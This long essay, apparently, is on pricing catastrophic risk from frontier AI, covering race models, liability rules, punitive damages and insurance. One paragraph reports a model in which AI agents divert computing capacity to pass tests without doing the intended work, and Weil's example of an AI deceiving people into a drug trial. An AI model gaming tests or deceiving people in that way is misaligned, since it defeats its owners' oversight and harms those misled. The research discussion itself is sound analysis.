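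Even those figures may be much too low, because the article assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year. The $10 trillion catastrophe has a probability of 0.01 percent, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and a load of four to six times that would be $4 billion to $6 billion. But a catastrophe bond covering the full loss would require investors to set aside $10 trillion. If they wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the load would be $500 billion, more than seven times the developer's revenue.

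Neither a market price nor a formula can settle the difference. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones are "all but uninsurable". Xu and colleagues' formula adds a margin based on the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. In the example, every catastrophe falls within the worst 5 percent of years, so that average is 20 times the subsidy, or about $29 billion. The premium then depends on what fraction of that average the insurer decides to add.

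The risk load is best left out of the main figure and reported separately as part of the premium avoided. Governments can often accept a smaller risk load because they spread losses over millions of taxpayers. Still, a $10 trillion loss would equal about a third of a year's American output, so taxpayers could reasonably want some compensation beyond the average loss.

### Catastrophes missing from the list

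The three losses also leave out disasters that nobody has foreseen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central difficulty with estimating catastrophic harm from AI. Drug safety analysts know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often a drug causes it, whereas analysts of frontier AI can't yet list the possible disasters, let alone assign them probabilities.

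Leaving out a scenario can distort the estimate as much as a wrong number can. If the example had missed a $2 trillion catastrophe with a probability of 0.05 percent, including it would raise the subsidy by $963 million, to $2.4 billion. A list of scenarios could also overstate the risk, for instance by including a vivid one that would fail at some practical step.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate each scenario's probability and cost. Both groups would repeat the work as they learn more. American terrorism insurers already do part of this. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

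Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were told to assume that the bomb had exploded, so they only had to estimate the damage. AI underwriters would also have to judge how likely each scenario was, with almost no history of similar events. Their work could expose omissions and show where experts disagree, but it probably wouldn't produce a single credible figure for the subsidy. Even with the same three catastrophes, the example's estimates range from $65 million to $10.4 billion a year.

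## Does the missing price favour developers who take more risk?

If five identical developers each receive the same $1.47 billion subsidy, none of them gains an advantage over the others. The subsidy makes frontier AI as a whole cheaper, so customers buy more of it than they would if its price covered its risk. One developer gains an advantage over another only if they create different amounts of risk or pay for different shares of it.

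### Two developers

Suppose developer A imposes an expected loss of $2 billion a year on other people. Developer B sells an equally good model but spends an extra $0.5 billion a year on safety, which cuts the expected loss it imposes on others to $0.4 billion a year.

| Billions of dollars per year | A | B | Who is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety spending | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Expected external loss | 2.0 | 0.4 | |
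| Developer's cost with no charge | 0 | 0.5 | A, by 0.5 |
| Developer's cost if it pays 8% of the loss | 0.16 | 0.53 | A, by 0.37 |
| Developer's cost if it pays the whole loss | 2.0 | 0.9 | B, by 1.1 |

B's safety work costs $0.5 billion and saves the public $1.6 billion in expected losses, but without a charge for risk it only makes B more expensive than A. The 8 percent row uses the share of the harm that the developer in the worked estimate expected to pay. B costs less than A only if developers pay more than about 31 percent of the expected loss.

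The charge also has to depend on each company's risk. Charging each company a flat $1.2 billion would raise as much money as charging both for their full losses, but A's costs would still be $0.5 billion lower than the other company's.

### Who gains most

The table leaves out what a catastrophe would cost the developer's own shareholders. Suppose the losses come from a $200 billion catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 percent at A and 0.2 percent at B. B's safety work cuts the chance by 0.8 percentage points, so it pays for itself if the catastrophe would also destroy more than $62.5 billion of the company's own value. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so a fall of less than 4 percent in its share price would be enough. Victims could not collect that lost value, but the prospect of losing it still gives a developer a reason to be careful.

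A start-up worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so the same safety work would save it only $40 million a year. The missing price therefore gives the largest advantage to companies with little to lose. More valuable companies also take too little care, but to a lesser degree. A developer that would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe that cost the public another $200 billion takes into account only a third of the total damage.

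Trout also concludes that limited assets are not the main problem at the leading developers, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $80 billion in cash. Trout supports this intuition with a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric. In their model, a firm takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest if it mainly fears bankruptcy from weak profits, but may take too much care if it mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident. Start-ups that must keep growing to keep their investors probably worry more about weak profits than about accidents.

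Late entrants are often far behind and have little to lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's most recent move. Companies have boards, lawyers and regulators, so the experiment is better evidence that the temptation exists than of how often companies give in to it.

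The missing price favours publishers of downloadable models because they cannot recall them. Suppose a flaw adds $120 million a year to expected losses and the developer discovers it after a month. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, which limits the added loss to $10 million. If people have downloaded the model and keep using it for three years, the added loss is $360 million. Without a charge for risk, the publisher bears almost none of the extra $350 million and also saves the cost of monitoring users.

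A large diversified group such as Google has more reason to be careful. Victims may be able to collect damages from its advertising business, and a disaster that hurt the whole economy would also reduce advertising. Google can also survive releasing a model late more easily than a start-up can. But a company may have reason to hurry if AI threatens to replace its existing business. Trout cites a 2022 newspaper report that called ChatGPT a "code red" for Google's search business.

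### What the race models show

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, but can make its system harder to keep safe. In the main version, each developer's expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − rX

Here σ is the chance that no disaster happens, q is the developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and d is what a disaster would cost the developer. The last term is the developer's spending on X units of computing power at price r.

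Collecting the terms that contain σ gives σ(q + d), so a developer values safety in proportion to q + d. If a disaster costs developers nothing except the prize, d is zero. A developer with an even chance of winning then values safety at 0.5, while one with a 10 percent chance values it at 0.1 and so has a fifth as much reason to prevent a disaster. If both had to pay for public losses worth ten times the prize, they would value safety at 10.5 and 10.1. Charging developers for the full public losses would therefore almost remove the relative difference between those ahead and those behind, as long as both could pay.

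The paper mainly studies cheaper computing power, which is a different kind of subsidy because a developer can spend it on safety as well as performance. A moderate discount for one developer can make disaster more likely, since the extra performance may make safety harder to achieve. A very large discount makes disaster less likely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful. Even helping the developer that fears a disaster more can increase the risk if its rival neglects safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer on selected values rather than proving them, and nobody knows which values describe real AI companies.

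A more recent model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), separates the effect of the missing price from that of the race. Three identical developers choose how much computing power to put into making their models more capable. A catastrophe would wipe out what all three have at stake, but the first to arrive is more likely to win a commercial prize.

| What influences each developer's speed | Chance of catastrophe |
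|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the danger its research adds | 75% |
| The prize, and all of the danger its research adds | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first, and a third of the danger | 12% |
| A common rule that sets one pace for all three | 6% |

Making developers count the danger they create for one another lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent, but removing the reward for arriving first lowers it more. The ignored danger and the reward also reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores most of the danger is freer to pursue the reward. Gan leaves out losses to the public, so a charge that covered them could slow the race more than the second row suggests.

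These percentages are either assumed or calculated from assumptions. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. The model does show why requiring more safety work may reduce risk less than expected. If all three developers must put 25 percent of their computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

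Rivalry is not always the reason for racing, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose profits grow as their AI improves. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the yearly chance of disaster is constant, both firms earn more by racing forever than by staying level with safety research whenever that chance is below

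(1 − g) × (growth rate of profits when both race)

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If safety research moves half as fast as the firms can and their profits would grow by 20 percent a year, the cutoff is 10 percent. Two firms that trusted each other completely would still prefer to race at a 9 percent yearly chance of disaster, because they would lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would race in fewer cases if they also bore some of society's losses.

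Their model makes more favourable assumptions about late entrants than the experiment did, because only the leading firm's capability creates danger. A firm that is behind can therefore race without adding any. In practice, a less capable AI model with poor safeguards might be more dangerous than the leader's.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether prices can restrain the AI systems themselves. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a score its owner does not care about, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. When agents divert capacity to raising the score, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. But the diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. Since that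 loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores, it weakens their incentive to do useful work.

Investors in this model allow for the chance of a common loss but ignore their own effect on it, so they may build too much AI capacity. In a version with two industries, they build too little in one of them, and a small charge in that industry makes people worse off. The firms within each industry are identical, so the model covers the benefit to a whole industry but not the advantage of a reckless company over a careful one. Pinter's central case has little diversion, but its numbers are weak evidence because they came from asking AI models for plausible values.

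### What caution costs

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. The company had already delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

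Anthropic does not appear to have published what the delay cost. If it pushed back all of the company's growth by six weeks, and growth continued at the third quarter's rate of 47 percent, revenue would be about 16 percent lower on any given date. That is roughly $2.8 billion over a quarter with the same revenue as the third. The real loss is probably smaller because much of the growth comes from existing models, but it could be larger if customers left for good for a rival's newer model.

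The figure is larger in Gan's contest. A developer that arrives six weeks after two level rivals sees its chance of winning fall from 33.3 to 30.9 percent. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the delay would cost about $24 billion, far more than B's safety spending. The delay would be worth that only if it cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the worked estimate, the total yearly chance of such a catastrophe was only 0.01 percent. A charge based on risks that small would help B compete with A but do little to slow a race for a prize that large. If the risks are closer to those in Gan's scenario, the charge could have a much larger effect.

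Anthropic's position reflects this cost. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but that any further slowing has to be industry-wide. In September six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed and has no penalties.

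### Do customers, staff and reputation punish recklessness?

The opposing case is that careful developers win business and employees. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in his November essay. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. Amodei has an interest in giving this account, but the delays of 2026 show that a developer will sometimes slow down without a charge for risk or a legal order. The delays are weaker evidence that developers care about strangers, since protecting a model from theft also protects the company's most valuable property.

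Trout argues that market pressure works well to prevent harm to customers but badly to prevent harm to strangers. A developer has a good commercial reason to stop its models from inventing facts, because doing so would win customers. But the people who lose power in a blackout may never have bought anything from the developer. Customers also cannot see whether a developer has reduced a yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000.

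Market pressure may also reduce some risks to third parties. A business that uses an AI agent does not want it to behave recklessly, and training that keeps the agent from damaging the business's files may also keep it out of a stranger's network. Market pressure is much less helpful against misuse, because an attacker may be a paying customer who wants fewer safeguards, and even an honest security engineer may prefer a model that refuses less often. Trout cites reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran some of them only after release.

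Developers also partly share the reputational damage from a disaster. If a disaster cut the combined value of five developers by $500 billion and the loss fell equally, the careless company would bear only $100 billion. Trout notes that American reactor owners built an effective system for policing one another only after Three Mile Island. One proposal would make AI developers jointly liable for a catastrophe.

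Investors have more information than customers, but they have reason to act only on the losses they would bear. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus has about 69,800 words on risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan quotes the Anthropic prospectus as warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus on those risks. Better disclosure could help customers and staff choose careful companies, but it would not make shareholders pay for other people's losses.

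### Do shareholders or customers keep the benefit?

Competition determines who keeps the subsidy. If every developer avoids the same cost and they compete hard on price, customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. If only A avoids the cost of safety work and B's higher costs set the market price, A's shareholders keep the extra $0.5 billion a year.

Who benefits from the missing charge also depends on whether the risk grows with sales. If each use of a model adds some risk, a charge would raise the cost of each use, so its absence probably lowers prices. If most of the risk comes from training the model, the missing charge is a fixed saving that developers can keep until competition forces them to spend it. In a race they may spend it on chips and researchers, so that suppliers and employees receive much of the benefit.

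Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers currently get much of any saving. Its prices fell, and Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of only 11 percent. But its market value implies that investors expect much larger profits later. If that value includes the benefit of not paying for risk, most of the gain has gone to the founders, employees and early investors. People who bought shares at the market price have already paid for that benefit, and would lose money if a government introduced an unexpected charge.

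Customers would notice a charge less. If Anthropic passed on the whole $1.47 billion from the worked estimate in proportion to its revenue, a $20 monthly subscription would cost about 43 cents more. If the $10 trillion catastrophe were ten times as likely, the increase would be about $3.

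## Could liability rules put the cost back on developers?

A government could make developers pay for more of their risk by changing what victims can recover in court, without setting a price itself. Legal scholars have proposed four main ways to do this. A developer might owe damages even if it was careful, pay extra for an accident that could have been far worse, cover what a bankrupt rival cannot pay, or follow rules taken from nuclear law. All four could reduce the cost that the developer in the worked estimate leaves other people to bear, which is $1.47 billion a year. But most of that cost comes from a $10 trillion catastrophe, which no developer could pay for.

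### Liability without proof of carelessness

Companies that blast rock or store explosives must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every precaution, because American courts treat such work as abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would apply the same rule, known as strict liability, to frontier AI. A developer would be liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that publish a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

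The rule would narrow the legal gap for physical harm. If courts let businesses claim income lost in an infrastructure failure, victims of the hypothetical blackout could also recover some of the $75 billion that negligence law excludes. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing would be exempt.

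Gabriel Weil is the main academic defender of strict liability for AI. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he points out that a court hearing a negligence case asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a heavy car. Likewise, a developer that releases a model nobody knows how to make safe might owe nothing for the harm it causes, as long as the developer installed every known safeguard. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil adds that negligence law requires only established precautions, while strict liability rewards developers for finding new ones.

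Ramakrishnan rejects this account of negligence, which Weil repeated in a July 2026 manuscript. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly decide that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless. Ramakrishnan found no AI case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. But there have been few AI cases, and none about a catastrophe.

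Judges may also hesitate to call AI abnormally dangerous. They rarely apply the label to companies that sell a dangerous item rather than use it, and an influential summary of American law excludes activities in common use. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, describes the risk that, if this choice is left to policy, decision-makers could class the industries they favour as ordinarily dangerous and apply a "lenient negligence rule", which then works as an economic subsidy.

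A more serious weakness of strict liability is that the developer may be unable to pay the damages. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the damages the developer would expect to pay under strict liability, both for this developer and for one with $150 billion in assets.

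| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Cost of programme, $ millions | Cost plus damages with $5 billion in assets | Cost plus damages with $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Basic | 1% | 10 | 60 | 1,510 |
| Advanced | 0.5% | 50 | 75 | 800 |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | 200 | 205 | 350 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the poorer developer picks the basic programme. Under negligence, it would pick the advanced programme if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because it would spend $50 million and owe nothing. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would pick the basic one again, because that would cost it $60 million instead of $200 million. Negligence therefore improves on strict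 liability only if courts set a standard of care that costs the developer less to meet than to ignore.

Under strict liability, the developer with $150 billion picks the comprehensive programme, as would any developer with more than $37.5 billion to lose. The objection is therefore strong for start-ups but weak for the richest developers, at least for a catastrophe of this size. It applies to nearly every developer when the damage is as large as in Ramakrishnan's other example, a choice between a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage and a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. A developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller one.

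### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes collecting damages from a developer before a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. If a developer causes an accident it can afford to pay for, and the accident shows that it was running a much larger risk, courts would award punitive damages for that larger risk on top of compensation for the actual harm.

Suppose an AI agent does $100 million of damage, and a jury finds that releasing it also created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that catastrophe was

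$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million

so the developer would pay $100 million in compensation and another $100 million in punitive damages. The method can even charge for extinction, after which nobody could sue. If everyone alive is worth $80,000 trillion, as in the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion.

Weil sets out a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each victim's punitive award is

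N × (victim's compensation / total expected compensation) × (E / average E)

Here N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. E measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, E is 0.2, and the award shrinks accordingly. The last term is meant to keep developers from focusing on small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk.

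The article suggests estimating expected total compensation from the harm the system has actually done, but this would undercharge developers whenever the smaller accident was itself unlikely. If the $100 million accident had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a $100 million punitive award would cost the developer $10 million on average. Charging for the full risk would require an award of $1 billion.

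Weil's proposal therefore depends on small, fairly common accidents. In the worked estimate, the $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If the only warning were the $10 billion accident, which has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the punitive award would have to be $100 billion. If victims won only half their cases, it would have to be $200 billion, more than the developer has. Weil accepts that the method works badly if such "warning shots" are unlikely.

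Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate the risk. Their estimates would vary widely, and a developer might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a regulator would have to make it earlier and with less information than a jury has after an accident. Safety tests could help courts and regulators estimate the risk. If testers put the chance that a model could carry out an attack at 1 percent, and the chance that it would do so if it could at 1 percent, the risk from that attack is 1 in 10,000.

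In the interview, Weil also argues that juries need only be right on average. That holds only if the developer can pay the awards that are too high. Suppose the correct award is $4 billion, but half of juries award nothing and half award $8 billion. A developer with $5 billion can't pay the larger award in full, so it expects to pay $2.5 billion on average instead of $4 billion.

The law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's own example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Each receives another $20 million, 200 times the compensation, because the system also posed a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to adopt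 this approach on their own, since they ignored a similar argument from more prominent scholars decades ago. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit might remain.

### Making other developers pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Gil Friedman, 2025) addresses the asset gap by proposing that if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, all the other frontier developers would have to pay the remaining damages. American states already have guaranty associations that work this way. When an insurer fails, the association pays its customers' claims and collects the money from the surviving insurers.

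Suppose five developers are jointly liable, each has $150 billion, and one of them causes $500 billion in damage. That developer would pay $150 billion and fail, the other four would pay $87.5 billion each, and the victims would receive the full $500 billion. After a $10 trillion catastrophe, all five together could pay only 7.5 percent of the damages. A reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* makes the similar point that joint liability raises the largest payable loss by less than tenfold.

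Gil Friedman also hopes to slow the race between developers. A company that might have to pay for its rival's disaster has a reason to inspect the rival's safety work and to share tools that make every model safer. Developers might need an exemption from competition law to cooperate in this way.

One objection is moral hazard, because a developer may take more risk if its competitors will share the bill. Gil Friedman replies that the others would pay nothing until the company at fault had exhausted its own money, so that company would lose as much as it does now. He also suggests an exception for a failing developer that is close to a major safety breakthrough, which seems unwise because any failing developer would have reason to claim it was close to one.

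His way of dividing the bill is also a problem. He suggests estimating each company's riskiness from its computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big the developer is. The careful developer in the earlier comparison spent an extra $0.5 billion a year on safety, but under this formula it might owe as much as its reckless rival. Trout criticises the old fees for government nuclear cover on similar grounds, because they depended on a reactor's maximum power and an owner could reduce them only by building a smaller reactor.

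### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes borrowing three rules from nuclear law for any event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable. They would also be exclusively liable, so victims could not sue the businesses that used the model. Finally, the law would cap what a developer owed and require it to insure that liability.

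Making developers exclusively liable saves legal costs and keeps one accident from triggering many insurance policies, but it also removes a reason for business users to be careful. Trout thinks this matters less as models become more autonomous, because developers can then prevent most accidents more cheaply than users can. That seems right when a model breaks into a network by itself, but less so when a power company ignores its own security.

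The cap is more controversial. Trout compares it with ordinary bankruptcy, as Horst did for reactors. A cap well above a developer's assets, backed by insurance, would leave victims better off than bankruptcy would. A higher cap would make that insurance unaffordable, and beyond about $200 billion, more liability would probably reduce the amount of AI work without making it safer.

A cap leaves part of the subsidy in place because the developer doesn't pay for losses above it. With a $200 billion cap, the developer in the worked estimate would pay for all of the $10 billion loss, two-fifths of the $500 billion loss and one-fiftieth of the $10 trillion loss. The next table compares this cap with the other rules, assuming that each developer has $150 billion and that insurers would cover the rest, up to the cap.

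| Rule | Expected payment, $ millions per year | Remaining subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, with liability in half of cases | 132.5 | 1,467.5 |
| Strict liability | 265 | 1,335 |
| Five developers share unpaid damages, with liability in half of cases | 337.5 | 1,262.5 |
| Strict liability with a $200 billion cap and full insurance | 320 | 1,280 |
| Strict liability, and five developers share unpaid damages | 675 | 925 |

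Trout may be right that a higher cap would not make developers much more careful. In the example with three safety programmes, a developer with $37.5 billion at stake already chooses the best one. But it also has to decide whether to release the model at all, and under the cap it would count only $320 million of a $1.6 billion risk. If the model is not worth its full risk, a correct price should lead to less AI work.

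Developers have also become much richer since Trout proposed the figure. If Google could pay $500 billion, a $200 billion cap would leave the victims of a $500 billion catastrophe with $300 billion less in compensation.

Weil rejects the nuclear model altogether. He argues that nuclear law can focus on compensating victims because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. He thinks AI developers should bear the risk of the largest losses because nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of liability and partly about whether developers would respond to a liability they could never pay.

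### Minimum assets, shareholders and parent companies

A law could instead require developers to hold enough money to cover their liability before they release a model. If the start-up with $5 billion had to hold $40 billion, strict liability would lead it to choose the comprehensive safety programme. Weil suggests a version of this, in which investors would provide the extra capital, as an alternative to compulsory insurance.

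Minimum asset rules are expensive, however. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for leaving $40 billion at risk, the requirement would cost $2 billion a year. That is ten times the expected harm remaining under the comprehensive programme, which is only $200 million a year even if the risks in that example are yearly. The rule would also exclude start-ups that could not raise the money, including those whose models' benefits outweighed their risks.

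Victims benefit only if other creditors don't take the money first. A law could give accident victims first claim on it. In the earlier example of a bankrupt developer with $60 billion left, this would raise the victims' share from $45 billion to $60 billion. Suppliers and lenders would then have more reason to ask about safety before signing a contract.

Liability rules could also make shareholders pay, in proportion to their holdings, any damages the company cannot. If a developer worth $1.75 trillion left $350 billion of damages unpaid, someone who had owned $10,000 of its shares would owe $2,000. Investors would pay less for shares in a reckless developer, which would raise its cost of capital. But courts would have to pursue millions of people, many of them abroad, and shareholders who saw a disaster coming could sell to someone with no assets to seize.

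Parent companies are easier to find. The Future of Life Institute bill covers companies that "train or control" frontier models. If courts decided that a parent controls its subsidiary's models, people harmed by an xAI model could collect damages from SpaceX, and Google could not protect its advertising profits by moving its AI work into a separate company. Investors might respond by taking minority stakes that give them most of the profit without legal control.

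Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider making directors and senior managers personally liable in some cases, for example if a developer caused a catastrophe after failing to hire independent investigators. The savings of these directors and managers would do little for the victims of a $500 billion disaster, but they decide how much risk to take. Personal liability might also restrain a company already facing ruin. Suppose a developer with $100 billion expects to lose a $300 billion lawsuit in two years. Its shareholders will get nothing unless it earns another $200 billion first, so they have a strong reason to support a reckless gamble.

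### Unpaid benefits and harms no court can trace

Liability can also make developers too cautious, because they pay for harms but do not collect all the benefits. Suppose a model's answers about medicine doses are worth $10 million a year to users, earn the developer $1 million and lead to $3 million of harm through misuse. Under strict liability, the developer would train the model to refuse such questions, and society would lose $7 million a year. Under negligence, a court could find that answering them was reasonable.

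Weil would pay developers for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He calls letting them avoid the cost of their risks "a poorly targeted implicit subsidy". Ramakrishnan answers that general support would not change a developer's decision to refuse the dose questions. A developer that received $9 million a year regardless of its model's answers would still refuse them, because answering would still lose it $2 million. The payment would have to depend on those answers, and no agency could set a price for every useful thing a model does.

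Ramakrishnan has the better argument about everyday harms. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because few useful answers carry a real risk of a billion-dollar disaster. One exception is the ability to find software flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers. A law limited to catastrophes could avoid most of the problem, but the Future of Life Institute's bill might not, because it adds up harm over any 12-month period as well as counting harm from a single event. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 separate deaths in a year. Counting only harm from single events would fix this.

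In 2025 Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because conflicting liability rules could hurt small developers. He thought it premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI were still new. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium threatened to create a "regulatory vacuum". New norms make it hard for a court to decide what reasonable care is, but that is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability, which applies whether or not the developer took reasonable care.

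Liability is harder to enforce against foreign developers. An American court can enforce a judgment by seizing a foreign developer's American assets, but a developer that has none can ignore it. Weil would like a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, enforce one another's judgments, though he admits this may not be feasible. Without one, stricter rules could give an advantage to developers who publish their models from abroad.

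Liability also cannot make a developer pay for pressuring its rivals to hurry. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which leads OpenAI to take less care and cause a disaster. No court would hold Meta responsible. In the worked estimate, this kind of pressure added $294 million a year to the losses the public bears. Under any of these rules, the developer's competitors would be liable for that harm.

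## Could insurance, catastrophe bonds or a public charge set the missing price?

A court can make a developer pay only after a catastrophe, when the developer may no longer have the money. An insurer, a group of investors or a government could instead charge the developer every year beforehand, but they would have to price the risk with very little evidence.

### How a premium changes a developer's choices

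Suppose a start-up with $100 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident for which it would be liable. Better safeguards costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. They would prevent $10 million a year of expected harm but save the start-up only $500,000, so it doesn't install them. Now suppose the law requires the start-up to insure the full $2 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $20 million a year without the safeguards and $10 million with them, so the start-up installs them.

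Insurance can also remove a developer's reason to install safeguards. A developer with $150 billion would pay for the accident from its own funds, so it installs the safeguards even without insurance. If it then buys full cover from an insurer that cannot check its safeguards and charges everyone the same premium, keeping them no longer saves it any money. This effect, called moral hazard, doubles the chance of an accident here. The table shows who installs the safeguards.

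| | No insurance | Same premium for everyone | Premium based on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $100 million | No | No | Yes |
| Developer with $150 billion | Yes | No | Yes |

Real policies cover only part of a catastrophe, which weakens the price signal. In the earlier comparison, developer A had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $200 billion loss, and developer B spent an extra $500 million a year to reduce that chance to 0.2 percent. An insurer that covered the first $2 billion would expect to pay out $20 million a year for A and $4 million for B. B's premium would be only about $16 million a year lower, far less than the extra $500 million it spent. To change A's behaviour, the insurer would have to refuse to cover A until it adopted better safeguards.

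Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between pricing a risk and controlling it when they tested their method on records of 1,000 real coding tasks by AI agents. Accurate premiums only moved the losses to the insurer, but stopping the riskiest actions for review reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent.

### When do insurers reduce harm?

According to Trout's December 2025 article, whether insurance makes an industry safer despite moral hazard depends on how distorted firms' incentives are without insurance and how much effort insurers put into correcting them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but completed the research before joining it.

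Trout finds other distortions at AI developers besides limited assets. A developer pays the whole cost of safety research that its rivals can copy. The company most willing to race may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit from safety research that helped any of them, and would have more experience of rare disasters than a young technology company.

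Insurers don't always try to make their customers safer. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Insurers in a competitive market have less reason to invest in safety, because a rival can offer a cheaper policy to a customer that has become safer. Customer-owned insurers, called mutuals, and insurers that specialise in one industry have the best record.

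Trout therefore opposes requiring many AI companies to buy perhaps $100 million of cover each for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete on price and learn about the risk only as claims came in. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would use insurers they own.

The alternative would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer that it did not own. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for ordinary cyber cover. Private insurers probably would not supply much more than $500 million.

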